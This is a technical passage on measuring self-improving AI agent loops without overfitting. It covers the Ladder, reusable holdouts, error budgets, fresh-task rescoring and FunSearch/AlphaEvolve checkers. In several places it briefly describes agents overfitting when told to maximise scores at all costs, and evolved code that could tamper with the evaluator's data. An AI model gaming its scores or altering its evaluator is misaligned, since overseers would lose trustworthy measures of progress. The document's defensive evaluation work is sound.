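### How much each answer gives away

Statisticians put an upper limit on the possible damage by counting what the proposer could have learned. Suppose the hidden test contains *n* randomly drawn tasks, and the proposer learns only whether the loop accepts each candidate. After *k* yes-or-no answers, the proposer has seen one of at most 2ᵏ sequences of answers. If the proposer's random choices are held fixed, each sequence leads to one candidate, so the process can produce at most 2ᵏ candidates.

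If someone picks a single candidate without reference to the tasks, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score is wrong by more than ε:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The chance that at least one of 2ᵏ candidates has such a large error is at most 2ᵏ times as high. Setting that product equal to δ, the risk the designers will accept, and solving for ε gives

error ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

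with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound covers every candidate the proposer could have reached, so it holds however cleverly the proposer uses the answers.

With 100 tasks and δ = 5%, the bound is 14 points before the first answer and 23 points after ten. With 400 tasks, it is just under 12 points after ten answers. Keeping the error within 5 points over 100 answers would take about 14,600 tasks.

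An exact score on 100 tasks can take 101 values, so it can reveal as much information as six or seven yes-or-no answers. Ten exact scores allow 101¹⁰ sequences, compared with 2¹⁰ for ten yes-or-no answers, which raises the bound from 23 points to 50.

Rejected submissions do little to wear out a test set if acceptances are rare, because few sequences of answers contain only a handful of acceptances. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) works through a case with 5,000 test examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. The seventh improvement could follow about 14 million different histories, compared with about a million billion for 50 unrestricted answers. The paper's error bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

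These bounds hold only if the proposer learns nothing else about the hidden tasks. Error messages, running times and logs all give it more information, and the outer agent in AIDE² reads noisy numerical grades. The hidden tasks must also be a random sample of the work the agent will do later. A bound based on 100 Python bugs doesn't cover bugs in another language.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only after a clear improvement. The designers choose a step size η, and the algorithm, called the Ladder, stores the best score reported so far. For each submission, it does the following:

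1. It scores the submission on the hidden data.
2. If the score beats the stored one by more than η, it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η, stores it and reports it.
3. Otherwise, it reports the stored score again.

A score between 0 and 1 can rise by η only about 1/η times, so most answers repeat an old number and reveal little. By counting the possible histories, Blum and Hardt prove that with *n* examples and *k* submissions, the reported score stays within about

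(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the best true score so far, up to a constant factor. On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack produces an error that grows with √(k/n). Under the Ladder, the number of submissions matters only through its logarithm. No method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n).

The guarantee assumes that the hidden examples are a random sample, and it covers only the best score among the submissions. It is also loose for small test sets. With 100 tasks and 100 candidates, the theorem allows an error of more than 70 points, and even with 10,000 tasks it allows about 15. For most loops that rewrite agents, the Ladder is therefore a sensible rule, but its guarantee is too loose to certify the best score.

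Blum and Hardt also give a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It compares the new submission with the stored one example by example and requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference. Under their attack with 4,000 labels, this version showed only a small bias, while the ordinary leaderboard became badly misleading. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting to correct, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder did no harm.

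Parallel search weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A loop has the same problem if it gives each of ten agents its own Ladder and lets them share results. A single shared Ladder would avoid this.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes another way to protect the hidden data. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, reveals something substantial only when results on the training data are misleading. When an analyst asks, for example, how accurate a model developed on the training data is, Thresholdout calculates its accuracy on both the training data and the hidden data. If the two are close, it only confirms that they are close. If they are far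 apart, it returns the hidden accuracy with random noise added.

The method sets the amount of noise using differential privacy, a data-protection technique that limits how much any one record can affect an answer. The analyst can therefore learn about the population but very little about any single hidden example.

The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this overfitting limit as a restriction and proposes an alternative. The guarantee also requires independent random examples and measurements within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Once the analyst reaches the overfitting limit, the designers have to stop answering or collect new data.

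In a self-improvement loop, the public score could replace the training accuracy. The proposer would then learn something new only when the public score was misleading. This suits an agent that mostly makes honest progress, but an agent in SpecBench would quickly use up the allowance, because public scores there often overstated private ones by more than 40 points.

Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which lets an analyst ask any yes-or-no question about the hidden data. It adds no noise and relies on one of the two answers being rare. An acceptance gate that rejects most candidates and returns no scores meets that condition.

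### Why old benchmarks have lasted

In practice, test sets usually wear out more slowly than these worst cases allow. Bertran and colleagues cite studies from 2019 that re-tested models on newly collected data and analyzed old competition leaderboards. In those studies, improvements on heavily reused benchmarks mostly carried over to new tests. Bertran and colleagues favor the explanation that a successful machine-learning strategy can be described briefly, as a familiar kind of model, a training method and a few settings, and that such a short description has little room for details of particular test examples.

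They tested this with Claude Opus agents on eight datasets. One agent searched for a good model using validation scores, and another summarized its strategy in a few words. A fresh agent then received only the summary and the training data. With 32-token summaries, the fresh agent reproduced most of the performance. One language-modeling strategy still worked at 16 tokens but failed at 8. In a second experiment, agents that learned only whether each submission beat the previous best did at least as well on these tasks as agents that saw exact scores.

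The agents overfit when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on other data. Fresh agents could not reproduce those false gains from short summaries.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence from a longer search. The team ran AIRA₂, a research agent from Meta, on 30 Kaggle competitions for up to 72 hours. They split the labeled data once, into 80% for training, 10% for scoring candidates during the search and 10% for choosing the final winner. The labels in the last two parts stayed hidden. A separate container scored every candidate on the same search set, and the agents saw only the score.

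With this protocol, the average percentile rank in the competitions rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. Without it, agents chose their own data splits and reported their own scores, and the average rank went from 56.8 to 56.3. (The paper's text puts the final advantage at 18.4 points, slightly less than these averages imply.) Choosing the winner on the search set worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky splits and faulty evaluation code, not memorization, caused the decline that earlier researchers saw in long searches, though they expect that real overfitting could appear with more computing power. Their comparison changes the splits, the hidden labels and the outside scoring together, so it doesn't show how much hiding the labels contributed.

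### Why small agent loops differ

Most of the test sets in Bertran and colleagues' study had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. A loop that rewrites a coding agent may have 100 tasks or fewer, because each one can take hours and cost several dollars to run. The agent's code and prompts can be thousands of lines long, enough to hold a lot of advice that suits particular tasks.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round, all scored on the same set of tasks. With 16 tasks, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 other tasks by 13 to 20 points. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. For 80 candidates with independent errors, the simple calculation gives gaps of up to about 30 points with 16 tasks and 8 points with 256. The test sets therefore wore out more slowly than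 the calculation predicts, but the 16-task scores were still too inflated to be a useful measure of progress.

False gains matter most when few real improvements remain. When Hu and Tang gave a newer model a starting instruction that already worked well, the reported gains in loops with 16 tasks averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two classification problems, but real performance fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second. Each average comes from four runs, but the reported gains were also too high in four more runs on each problem.

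Hiding the test tasks from the proposer only partly stops a loop from overstating its gain. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) ran a loop that made 100 decisions using the same 60 tasks. The loop overstated its gain by 6.8 points when the proposer saw the tasks and by 4.6 points when it did not. The remaining error came from choosing among many candidates on one small set. With 240 tasks, the error was about 1 point whether or not the proposer saw them.

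### Margins and repeated runs

A gate can guard against luck by requiring a candidate to win by more than the likely noise. It should compare the two agents task by task, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't help determine which is better. If the agents differ on 20 of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 7 for two independent scores near 50%.

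Hamm and Zhang tested such margins on a prompt that already worked well, which left few real improvements to find. They ran ten loops per setting. Each loop consisted of 100 decisions, with 300 new tasks drawn for each one.

| Required margin | Changes accepted | Accepted without a real gain | Runs where the true average fell by over 2 points | Average final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 54 | 7 of 10 | 3.7 points |
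| One standard error | 39 | 9 | 0 of 10 | 3.4 points |
| Two standard errors | 12 | 4 | 0 of 10 | 1.3 points |

A margin of one standard error prevented most of the useless changes and blocked almost no useful ones. A margin of two standard errors blocked many useful changes as well, and two of the ten runs that used it accepted no changes. A margin large enough for a mathematical guarantee would have been stricter still. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations, with 100 tasks in each of six categories, the guarantee required a margin of 19 points, and the gate accepted one change in 18,000 runs.

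An average can also hide a serious loss. In another experiment, 30 loops checked only the average, and 13 of them at some point used a prompt that scored over 20 points below the starting prompt on one category of problem. All of these losses had disappeared by the end, so a final test would have missed them. Designers can prevent such losses by setting a minimum score for each category, based on the starting agent's score. If the gate instead compares each candidate with the current agent and allows a 5-point loss, ten accepted changes could lower a category's score by 50 points.

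Repeated runs reduce a different kind of noise, the variation between runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, running each task five times lowers the standard error from 5 points to 2.2. If it always solves half the tasks and always fails the others, repetition doesn't lower the error, because the only uncertainty is whether those 100 tasks are typical. Real agents fall in between. Repetition makes a loop less likely to accept a lucky run, but the loop can still overfit its agent to the tasks.

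### Error budgets

Suppose a candidate solves 15 tasks that the current agent fails and fails 5 that the current agent solves. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favorable would occur about 2% of the time. That is fairly convincing for one candidate, but in a loop that tests 100 candidates that are only as good as the current agent, about two would do this well by luck. An error budget makes each test stricter so that the total risk of accepting a candidate by luck stays below a chosen limit over the run.

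The Statistical Gödel Machine applies this idea to self-improvement. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that would change its own code only after proving that the change was useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. The loop may search in any way it likes, but it must then freeze the candidate and test it on newly drawn data. If the total risk is δ, the *k*th test may use

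αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ = 5%, the first test allows a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow, so if each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is also at most 5%. This limit holds only if the objective stays the same and the agent cannot alter the evaluator or reset the count of tests.

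In one simulation, a loop without confirmation tests accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine never did, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. Testing every candidate at a fixed 5% level also produced no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine. In a real training experiment, the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted an image classifier that improved by 11.9 points in the confirmation test. It then rejected a second candidate that had gained 0.4 points during development but nothing in the test. These two decisions can show that the procedure works, but they are too few to measure how often it fails. Wu and colleagues now describe their earlier, longer training runs as exploratory.

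Collecting new data for every test is expensive. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget to a fixed test set. Its method, REUSE, returns only the gate's decision and divides the allowed risk among all the decision histories that could have occurred. In 30 runs of a 200-round search for a better classifier of forest types, with 2,000 test examples, a gate that always took the best score accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 brought no real improvement. REUSE accepted about 96, all of them real improvements. The final classifiers were about equally good, with average gains of 7.04 and 7.02 points, so the false acceptances had only made the record of accepted changes less trustworthy.

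Hu and Tang also found that stricter gates did not produce better agents. With 16 tasks, agents produced with two of their gates scored about 2 points lower than agents produced by simply picking the best score, a difference that could be due to chance. A conventional significance test did much worse on one problem, where it lost 7 points with one model and 12 with another because it rejected too many real improvements.

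A loop with 100 bug-repair tasks has too few tasks for an error budget this strict. Suppose REUSE has a 5% budget and tests one candidate per round. By round 50, after three accepted changes, REUSE requires a result that luck would produce less than once in 19 billion tries. If the candidate and the current agent differ on 20 tasks and the candidate wins all 20, the probability of that happening by luck is about one in a million, so REUSE would still reject the candidate. A loop of this size can still use a modest margin and withhold exact scores, but it needs more tasks or new ones to replace the old to keep its measurements reliable over a long run.

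## What does scoring again on fresh tasks add?

Scoring again on fresh tasks shows whether a gain holds on tasks the loop didn't use to choose the winner. A hidden set can't show this once the loop has used it for selection. If the fresh tasks were created after the loop chose its winner, their answers also can't have leaked into the agent's prompts or memory.

Researchers can get part of this protection by reserving some tasks at the start and using them only at the end. Wang and colleagues did this with the 89 command-line tasks in their study of harness evolution. The loop used 45 tasks to rewrite the agent and 10 to choose the best version, which left 34 for a final test. On those 34, the original and rewritten agents both averaged 63.2% across three language models. The rewritten agent gained 1.2 points with one model and lost 1.4 with another, about one solved attempt in each case.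 This test removes the effects of selection, but it can't rule out leakage because the tasks came from a public benchmark.

### Four sources of new tasks

Some benchmarks collect problems with known dates. LiveCodeBench takes them from programming contests, and SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench take them from bug reports on GitHub. Designers can then score the loop's winner again using only problems that appeared after the loop chose it and after the language model's training data ends.

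*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to collect such tasks automatically. The software started with about 450,000 code changes linked to reported issues and kept about 153,400 that met basic conditions, such as including both a fix and new or changed tests. A language model worked out how to install each project, and the software then ran the tests, keeping a task only if at least one test failed before the human fix and all relevant tests passed after it. This produced 21,336 Python tasks, of which 294 became a benchmark. A later version, *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), has 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages.

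This method can use a bug only after developers have merged a fix, so the fix is usually public by the time an agent attempts the task. A recent enough fix won't be in the model's training data, but designers still have to remove the project's later history and restrict network access.

Generated tasks are much easier to replace, because a new random seed is enough to produce a new set of games, delivery routes or matrices, and nobody can have published the answers. But the new instances come from the same generator, so they share its patterns. In the QR factorization contest, new matrices from the same generator exposed many numerical failures, yet code specialized for that generator's patterns would still work on them.

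Real events provide new tasks for forecasting programs. A loop that picks a weather model on Monday can score it on the rest of the week's weather, which nobody could have leaked. Designers can also test an agent in regular use on requests that arrive after they select it. Both methods require waiting, and one week's weather or requests may not be typical.

Testing an agent on a different kind of task can show whether it has become too specialized, as AIDE²'s outside benchmarks did, while new tasks of the same kind can't. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an earlier method, Meta-Harness, to rewrite an agent on 100 software tasks. The agent gained 2.0 points on those tasks, but its score fell from 73.2% to 69.0% on DeepSWE, a benchmark drawn from entirely different projects. In 12.7% of paired attempts, the rewritten agent succeeded where the original had failed, and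 in 16.8% it failed where the original had succeeded. Some of these differences would appear even if the same agent ran twice.

A strong agent has more successes to lose than failures to repair. Suppose the original solves a share *p* of the tasks, and the rewrite repairs a share *r* of its failures and breaks a share *q* of its successes. Then

change in score = (1 − *p*)*r* − *pq*

When *p* = 0.73, a rewrite that repairs 30% of the failures gains about 8 percentage points, but it loses about as much if it also breaks 11% of the successes.

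A lower score on a different task family doesn't prove that the original gain was false, because an agent can get better at one kind of work and worse at another. Designers who care only about bug repair learn more from testing the agent on new bugs than on other kinds of tasks.

### A schedule for the bug-repair loop

Suppose the bug-repair loop pauses after every five accepted changes. The designers collect 100 bugs that developers have fixed since the last check. They freeze the current agent and run it on those bugs alongside the original agent and the last version that passed a check. All the agents use the same language model, tools and time limit.

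| Bugs solved out of 100 | Original agent | After 5 changes | After 10 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old hidden set | 40 | 49 | 55 |
| First new batch | 34 | 44 | Not yet built |
| Second new batch | 45 | 54 | 50 |

At the first check, the current agent solves 44 of the new bugs and the original agent solves 34, a gain of 10. The new bugs are harder than the old set, where the two agents solved 49 and 40, so comparing the current agent's new score with the original agent's old score would show a gain of only 4. The second batch is easier. The agent with ten changes solves 50 of these bugs, 4 fewer than the previous version, even though its score is higher than the 44 from the first check.

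The difficulty of fresh tasks can drift because the mix of projects changes or because developers fix the easiest bugs first. The language model's provider may also update the model between checks. Running the original agent again alongside the others exposes them all to the same changes, which reusing its old scores would not do.

The comparison is still noisy. If the new agent and the original get different results on 22 bugs in the first batch, the standard error of the 10-point gain is about 4.6 points.

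The designers should choose a rollback rule before they see the results. For example, they might keep a new version if it beats the last confirmed version by more than one standard error, roll back if it loses by more than one, and otherwise collect more bugs. At the second check, the new version is 4 points behind. If the two versions differ on 20 bugs, that gap is within one standard error, so the designers would collect more bugs. If the loop does roll back, it should also restore the agent's earlier memory and notes, because notes written after the restored version could lead the proposer to repeat the changes.

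Once a batch has influenced this decision, it is no longer fresh. It can still replace the old hidden set, whose tasks can become practice material. The loop then has to score its current agent, and any archived agents that might become parents, on the new hidden set before comparing them with more candidates. The designers also need another unused batch for their final reported result.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a stricter schedule that collects new reference data after every accepted change. The old results describe an agent that the loop has replaced, and the loop also used them to choose the replacement. In their procedure, the current agent and the frozen candidate both run repeatedly on the sampled user tasks. The more the mix of tasks changes during a long run, the smaller the guaranteed total gain. This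 theoretical allowance for drift doesn't give designers an estimate of how much drift to expect.

### Which loops refresh their tasks

Most loops that rewrite agents don't refresh their tasks during a run. RiseHarness, the system in *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026), tests each version it keeps at least twice on every development task, but the tasks stay the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² also keep the same scoring tasks throughout.

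Several recent studies save some tasks for the end. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) uses one set of tasks to drive changes, a second to select candidates, and a third only for the final test. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tests on both reserved tasks and five benchmarks that the first stage of evolution never used.

Researchers can also track progress without replacing the test tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) tests the starting agent and several later versions on one fixed set of tasks. The results never feed back into the loop, so reusing the tasks doesn't make them a less reliable test, as using them to select agents would.

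The clearest examples of refreshing tasks during a run come from experiments where new data is easy to get. The Statistical Gödel Machine draws new data for each confirmation test, and Hamm and Zhang drew 300 new tasks for each decision in some of their loops.

### Scoring every saved version

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, November 2026) reports separate scores for every iteration of its runs. Claude Opus 5 improved programs for six tasks, such as packing circles, playing the number game 2048 and matching product records. Its instructions contained one of four short statements of values, a sentence saying it had no values, or unrelated text of similar length. Each combination of task and instructions had 10 runs of 15 iterations. After each run, a separate scorer tested the program saved at each iteration on data from outside the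 agent's workspace, for a total of 5,400 programs across all runs.

In circle packing, the agent worked with odd numbers of circles from 27 to 99, while scoring used even numbers, so stored answers were useless. The test for 2048 used 30 games with new seeds. But one task used test cases from a 2024 programming contest, and the model may have been trained on published solutions.

Stating values that favored openness to change led to better programs than stating no values. In a comparison of random programs from the two groups, the openness program was 38 percentage points more likely to score higher than lower across all tasks. Programs written under values that favored conservation were 27 points more likely to score lower than higher against the same baseline.

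The scores for each iteration also helped show when some differences appeared. In circle packing, agents with self-transcendence values, which emphasize concern for others, finished ahead of agents with no stated values but were no better on average over the whole run, so their lead probably came late. A final test alone could not have shown this. Liang and colleagues use the last version's score as their main result. Choosing each run's best version by its held-out score would have meant using the test data for selection.

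*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) gave nine language models up to 20 rounds to improve a simple harness. The models could score their changes on 160 visible tasks. Another 448 tasks from the same five benchmarks stayed closed until the end, when they were used to score only each model's final version. On these closed tasks, the starting harness scored 29.7 and the best rewritten one, by GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 46.3. A combination of human-built harnesses scored 47.5.

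Most of that gain came from search tasks, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5 after GPT-5.6 Sol added tools for finding and reading web pages. On office tasks, the score rose only from 38.4 to 41.6. The search questions come from public benchmarks, so an agent with web access might find published answers. The researchers also selected tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, so the overall gain is probably larger than it would be on an ordinary sample from the same benchmarks.

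The visible scores were higher than the final ones. GLM-5.2's best score so far on the visible tasks averaged 51.0 over the 20 rounds, but its final harness scored 43.5 on the closed tasks. The researchers had matched the two sets for difficulty, so harder tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Luck or fitting to the visible tasks may explain some of it. Huang and colleagues suggest that models often made harmful changes in later rounds, which would also lower the final score because the benchmark tests the last harness rather than the best one. Scoring every saved harness on the closed tasks would help separate these explanations.

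### Reporting standards

In their November 2026 survey, Shah and Kathrotia recommend separate sets of tasks for search, selection and final testing, ideally from different benchmarks. They ask researchers to compare the final harness with the exact starting harness, on both the original kind of task and a different kind. They also recommend reporting the cost of the search separately from the cost of using the finished agent, and testing that agent with at least two language models. The starting harness should get the same computing budget, they advise, to check that the gains don't come from extra attempts alone.

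A loop can meet these standards with a single test at the end. The survey mentions continuously refreshed tasks only as a direction for future research. All the held-out tasks in its experiment came from an established public benchmark.

### Cost, small samples and shared flaws

Scoring again on fresh tasks is expensive when each task requires a full agent run. Running three agents three times each on 100 bugs takes 900 attempts, so each check costs $2,700 at $3 an attempt. Liang and colleagues could test thousands of programs partly because each game of 2048 took at most one second of processor time.

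Small batches can leave even a large gain uncertain. The TransHarness method raised one agent's score from 89.9% to 95.5% on 89 command-line tasks, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from −1.1 to 12.4 points. On DeepSWE's 113 tasks, the method's best agent gained 3.2 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 8.8, even though Xia and colleagues ran each task three times. In the bug-repair example, if two agents differ on a fifth of the bugs, it takes about 320 bugs for a 5-point gain to equal two standard errors.

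New tasks can also have the same flaws as the old ones. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether a task's tests were sound, and it agreed with human labels 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. Their software found a working installation method for at least one task in only 31% of projects, so the collection overrepresents projects that are easy to install.

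Checking that the human fix passes the tests doesn't show that the tests would reject a bad fix. If a loop produces an agent that writes fixes like those the maintainers rejected in METR's study, the agent will keep scoring well on new bugs with equally weak tests.

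## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve check answers by program?

Even new tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail. For certain problems, an exact checker can examine the whole answer instead. Google DeepMind has built two loops around such problems. It published FunSearch in *Nature* in December 2023 and announced its successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025.

### Hard to find, easy to check

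An exact checker helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, recommend FunSearch for problems of this kind, where checking an answer stays practical even as the problem gets larger and finding one often becomes too slow.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. In *n* dimensions, a point is a list of *n* numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if their numbers in each position add up to a multiple of 3. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be.

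In two dimensions there are nine points. Suppose a candidate produces (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The checker adds up every group of three:

| Group | Sum modulo 3 |
|---|---|
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | (1,1) |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | (1,2) |
| (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,2) |

No sum is (0,0), so the set passes and scores 4. If the candidate adds (2,2), the checker rejects the set because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3.

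The same check works in eight dimensions, where there are 6,561 points. A set of 512 points contains about 22 million groups of three, which an ordinary computer can check in seconds. Finding such a set is much harder because there are roughly 10⁷⁶⁰ possible combinations, according to Ellenberg and colleagues.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. Davis (2024) gives the previous record as 496 in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*. The check proves that the largest cap set has at least 512 points, but it can't show that no larger one exists. Davis explains that this would require ruling out every larger set, and mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions.

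### FunSearch step by step

A FunSearch user writes a short program with three functions. For the cap set problem, `priority` gives each point a number, `solve` uses those numbers to build a set, and `evaluate` returns the size of the set. The language model may rewrite only `priority`, and the other two functions stay fixed throughout the search.

The `solve` function sorts all the points by priority, then adds each one in order unless it would complete a line with two points already in the set. A poor priority function therefore still produces a valid set, but a small one. The order makes no difference in two dimensions, where this procedure always ends with four points, but it matters a great deal in eight. When Ellenberg and colleagues ran their own version of FunSearch eight times with each of seven language models, the best eight-dimensional set from each run had between 316 and 448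 points.

Each round of the search has five steps:

1. FunSearch picks two priority functions from its database, favoring those with high scores.
2. It puts them in a prompt in order of score, followed by the first line of a new function for the language model to complete.
3. It runs the program with the new function in a sandbox.
4. `solve` builds a set and `evaluate` counts its points.
5. If the program ran properly, FunSearch stores the new function and its score in the database.

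The database consists of several groups of programs, called islands, that evolve separately. From time to time, FunSearch clears the half of the islands with the lowest best scores and restarts them with programs from the others. This makes the whole search less likely to get stuck on one idea.

Only `solve` ensures that every set is valid, because `evaluate` just counts the points. `solve` calls the evolved function directly, so a function that altered the data `solve` was using could in principle produce an invalid set. The sandbox protects the rest of the system, but it doesn't separate `solve` from the evolved function. However, DeepMind published the 512 points, so anyone can check that they form a valid set without trusting FunSearch or its language model.

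Users can also put extra requirements into `solve`. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like γⁿ, but the exact value of γ is unknown. FunSearch raised the proven lower bound for γ from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project, then noticed a symmetry in the evolved code. The team used the symmetry to narrow the search, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

### Repeated use of an exact score

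The cap set checker examines every group of three points in a proposed set and returns the same result each time, so the best set from a million attempts is as large as its score. The score therefore stays reliable with repeated use, unlike a score on a hidden test set.

A search can rely on such a score for more than a million calls to the language model. Davis describes a FunSearch run on a related problem in which the first program scored 1,161 points below the best possible result. The gap was 468 after 840 calls and 75 after 88,548, and the search reached the best possible result after 1,732,100 calls.

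For the same reason, users can run several searches and keep the best answer. Ellenberg and colleagues did eight short runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash at a total cost of $4, and the best one found a cap set of 379 points. Two much longer runs, at $25 each, found sets of 370 and 349 points.

Leakage doesn't make the answer wrong either. Ellenberg and colleagues warn that any model trained after 2023 may have seen the program behind the 512-point set. That would spoil a comparison of how well models search, but a copied cap set would still be valid. The check also works no matter what produced the candidate. According to Davis, the FunSearch team replaced the language model with hand-written rules for changing programs. The search became far slower, but after 1.5 million steps it reached a result that impressed Davis.

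FunSearch loses part of this protection when users want a general method instead of a single answer. In online bin packing, a packing rule must put items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, without knowing which items come next. A program can check exactly that no bin is overfull, but FunSearch scores the rule by its average result on a collection of problems, so the rule might do worse on other mixtures of items. The evolved rule's gain over a standard rule depends on the items. On one benchmark, the evolved rule used 5.30% more bins than the ideal, compared with 5.81% for the standard rule. On another, the figures were 0.03% and 3.79%.

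### What AlphaEvolve changes

FunSearch evolves a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) can evolve hundreds of lines across a whole file. The user marks the blocks of code that may change, and a model proposes each edit by writing the exact text to replace and its replacement. AlphaEvolve then applies the edit and scores the new program.

The user also supplies the evaluation function, which takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers for AlphaEvolve to maximize. For a mathematical problem, the function might run the candidate to produce a graph, check that the graph has the required property, and return its size. For an engineering problem, it might run a simulation or train a machine-learning model.

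Users can arrange the tests in stages of rising difficulty, so that a candidate advances only if it does well enough on the earlier ones. This saves computing time, which matters because a single AlphaEvolve evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, whereas FunSearch needed evaluations that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. The early stages need to be chosen with some care, since a program that is mediocre on small cases but excellent on large ones would never reach the large cases.

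AlphaEvolve can also optimize several metrics at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when they cared about only one metric. They suggest that programs that do well on different metrics tend to have different structures, and so give the language models a wider range of ideas to build on.

Some qualities, such as a program's simplicity, are hard to express as a formula. For these, users can have a language model grade the candidates, and either add its grades to the scores or discard candidates that fall short. A model that can only discard candidates may reject good ones, but it can't make a wrong answer pass the exact check. A model whose grades count toward the total score has more influence, because a high grade could make up for a weakness elsewhere.

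### A mathematical result: 48 multiplications

The textbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method reduces this to 49. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 and works for matrices of complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

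A program can prove that such a method works for every pair of matrices, without testing any. The multiplication of two complex numbers, *a* + *bi* and *c* + *di*, provides a smaller example. The usual method needs four products: *ac*, *bd*, *ad* and *bc*. Three are enough, because

(a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd = ad + bc

Expanding the brackets shows that the two sides are equal for all numbers. For a method of multiplying 4 × 4 matrices, a checker expands the 48 products and compares all 4,096 coefficients with those of the true matrix product. If they all match, the method is correct.

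AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods. The program starts with approximate decimal numbers and adjusts them to reduce the error. Because a nearly correct method is still wrong, the evaluator rounds each number to the nearest whole or half number, which leaves no small numerical errors for the search to exploit. The evaluator then scores the program by the fewest multiplications it achieves and how often it reaches that number from different random starting points.

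In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) questions how useful the result is. Many applications multiply matrices of real numbers, but the new method still requires some complex multiplications, each of which takes three real ones. He calculates that the method would need between 50 and 144 real multiplications for real matrices, more than Strassen's 49. The checker still confirms that the method is correct and uses 48 multiplications, but a person has to decide whether that was the right thing to count.

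### An engineering result: assigning jobs to machines

Google also used an early version of AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centers. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are still free, and those processors then go to waste. The evolved rule gives each machine the score

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score, although the scheduling system also considers other objectives.

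Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 20 processors and 10 gigabytes free, so *c* is 0.1, *m* is 0.8 and the score is about −9. The job goes to A because its score is higher. On B, the job would have left 18 processors free but only 2 gigabytes of memory.

The scheduling system first finds the machines that can run the job, and the rule only ranks those, so even a bad rule can't send a job to a machine without room for it. FunSearch divides the work between `solve` and `priority` in a similar way.

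During the search, AlphaEvolve scored each candidate rule by how much capacity it saved in a simulator that used records of past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google introduced it across all its data centers. Measurements there confirmed the simulation, and the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing resources.

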